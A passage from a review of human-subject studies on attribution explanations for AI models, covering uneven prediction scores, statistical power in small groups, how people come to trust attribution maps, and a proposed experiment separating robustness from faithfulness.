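In the prediction task, some participants scored close to 30 out of 30 and others about 15, which is what guessing would give. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found similarly uneven results when 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series from explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than slightly lowering everyone's accuracy. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and not every difference in correctness led to a difference in understanding.

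This makes small groups especially unreliable. If half of the participants score 30 and half score 15, the standard deviation is 7.5. Two groups of ten then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if their true averages are about 9 questions apart. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 3 questions, or ten percentage points, each group needs about 100 people. Smoothing improves infidelity on photographs only modestly, so the effect of this improvement on people could easily be too small for any of these experiments to detect.

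The tasks are also far from ordinary use. Nofshin and colleagues picked settings in which simulated participants had already shown a difference between explanations, so their results show that the choice of explanation can matter, but not how often it does. Neither they nor Colin and colleagues tested people who use such models in their work. A radiologist, for example, has knowledge that can help them correct a bad map but can also lead them to trust a plausible one too much.

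### Trust in a steady map

People might trust an attribution map more because it looks the same on similar cases, whether or not it is accurate. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first worked with attributions alone. Two expressed strong trust, which they based on how plausible and coherent the explanations were. When participants could also strengthen or weaken parts of the model and see the effect on its prediction, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded. Everyone did the two stages in the same order, so the change may have other causes, but the first stage shows that people can trust an attribution without testing the model.

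Steadier explanations may not always increase trust. Nofshin and colleagues cite a study by Jesus and colleagues in which experts liked LIME least because its explanations varied the least, and they take this to mean that the explanations were too robust. That interpretation is doubtful because LIME can highlight the same few features for most cases and still give very different explanations after small changes to the input, as it did in many of the robustness tests.

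No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied robustness and faithfulness separately with human participants. A study could do this with a linear function. One group would see the true weights plus a constant error, and another would see the true weights plus an error of the same length whose direction changes randomly with each input. For Gaussian perturbations, both explanations have the same infidelity, but the first is perfectly robust and the second is not. Asking participants how confident they are in each answer would also show whether the constant error makes them surer of their mistakes.
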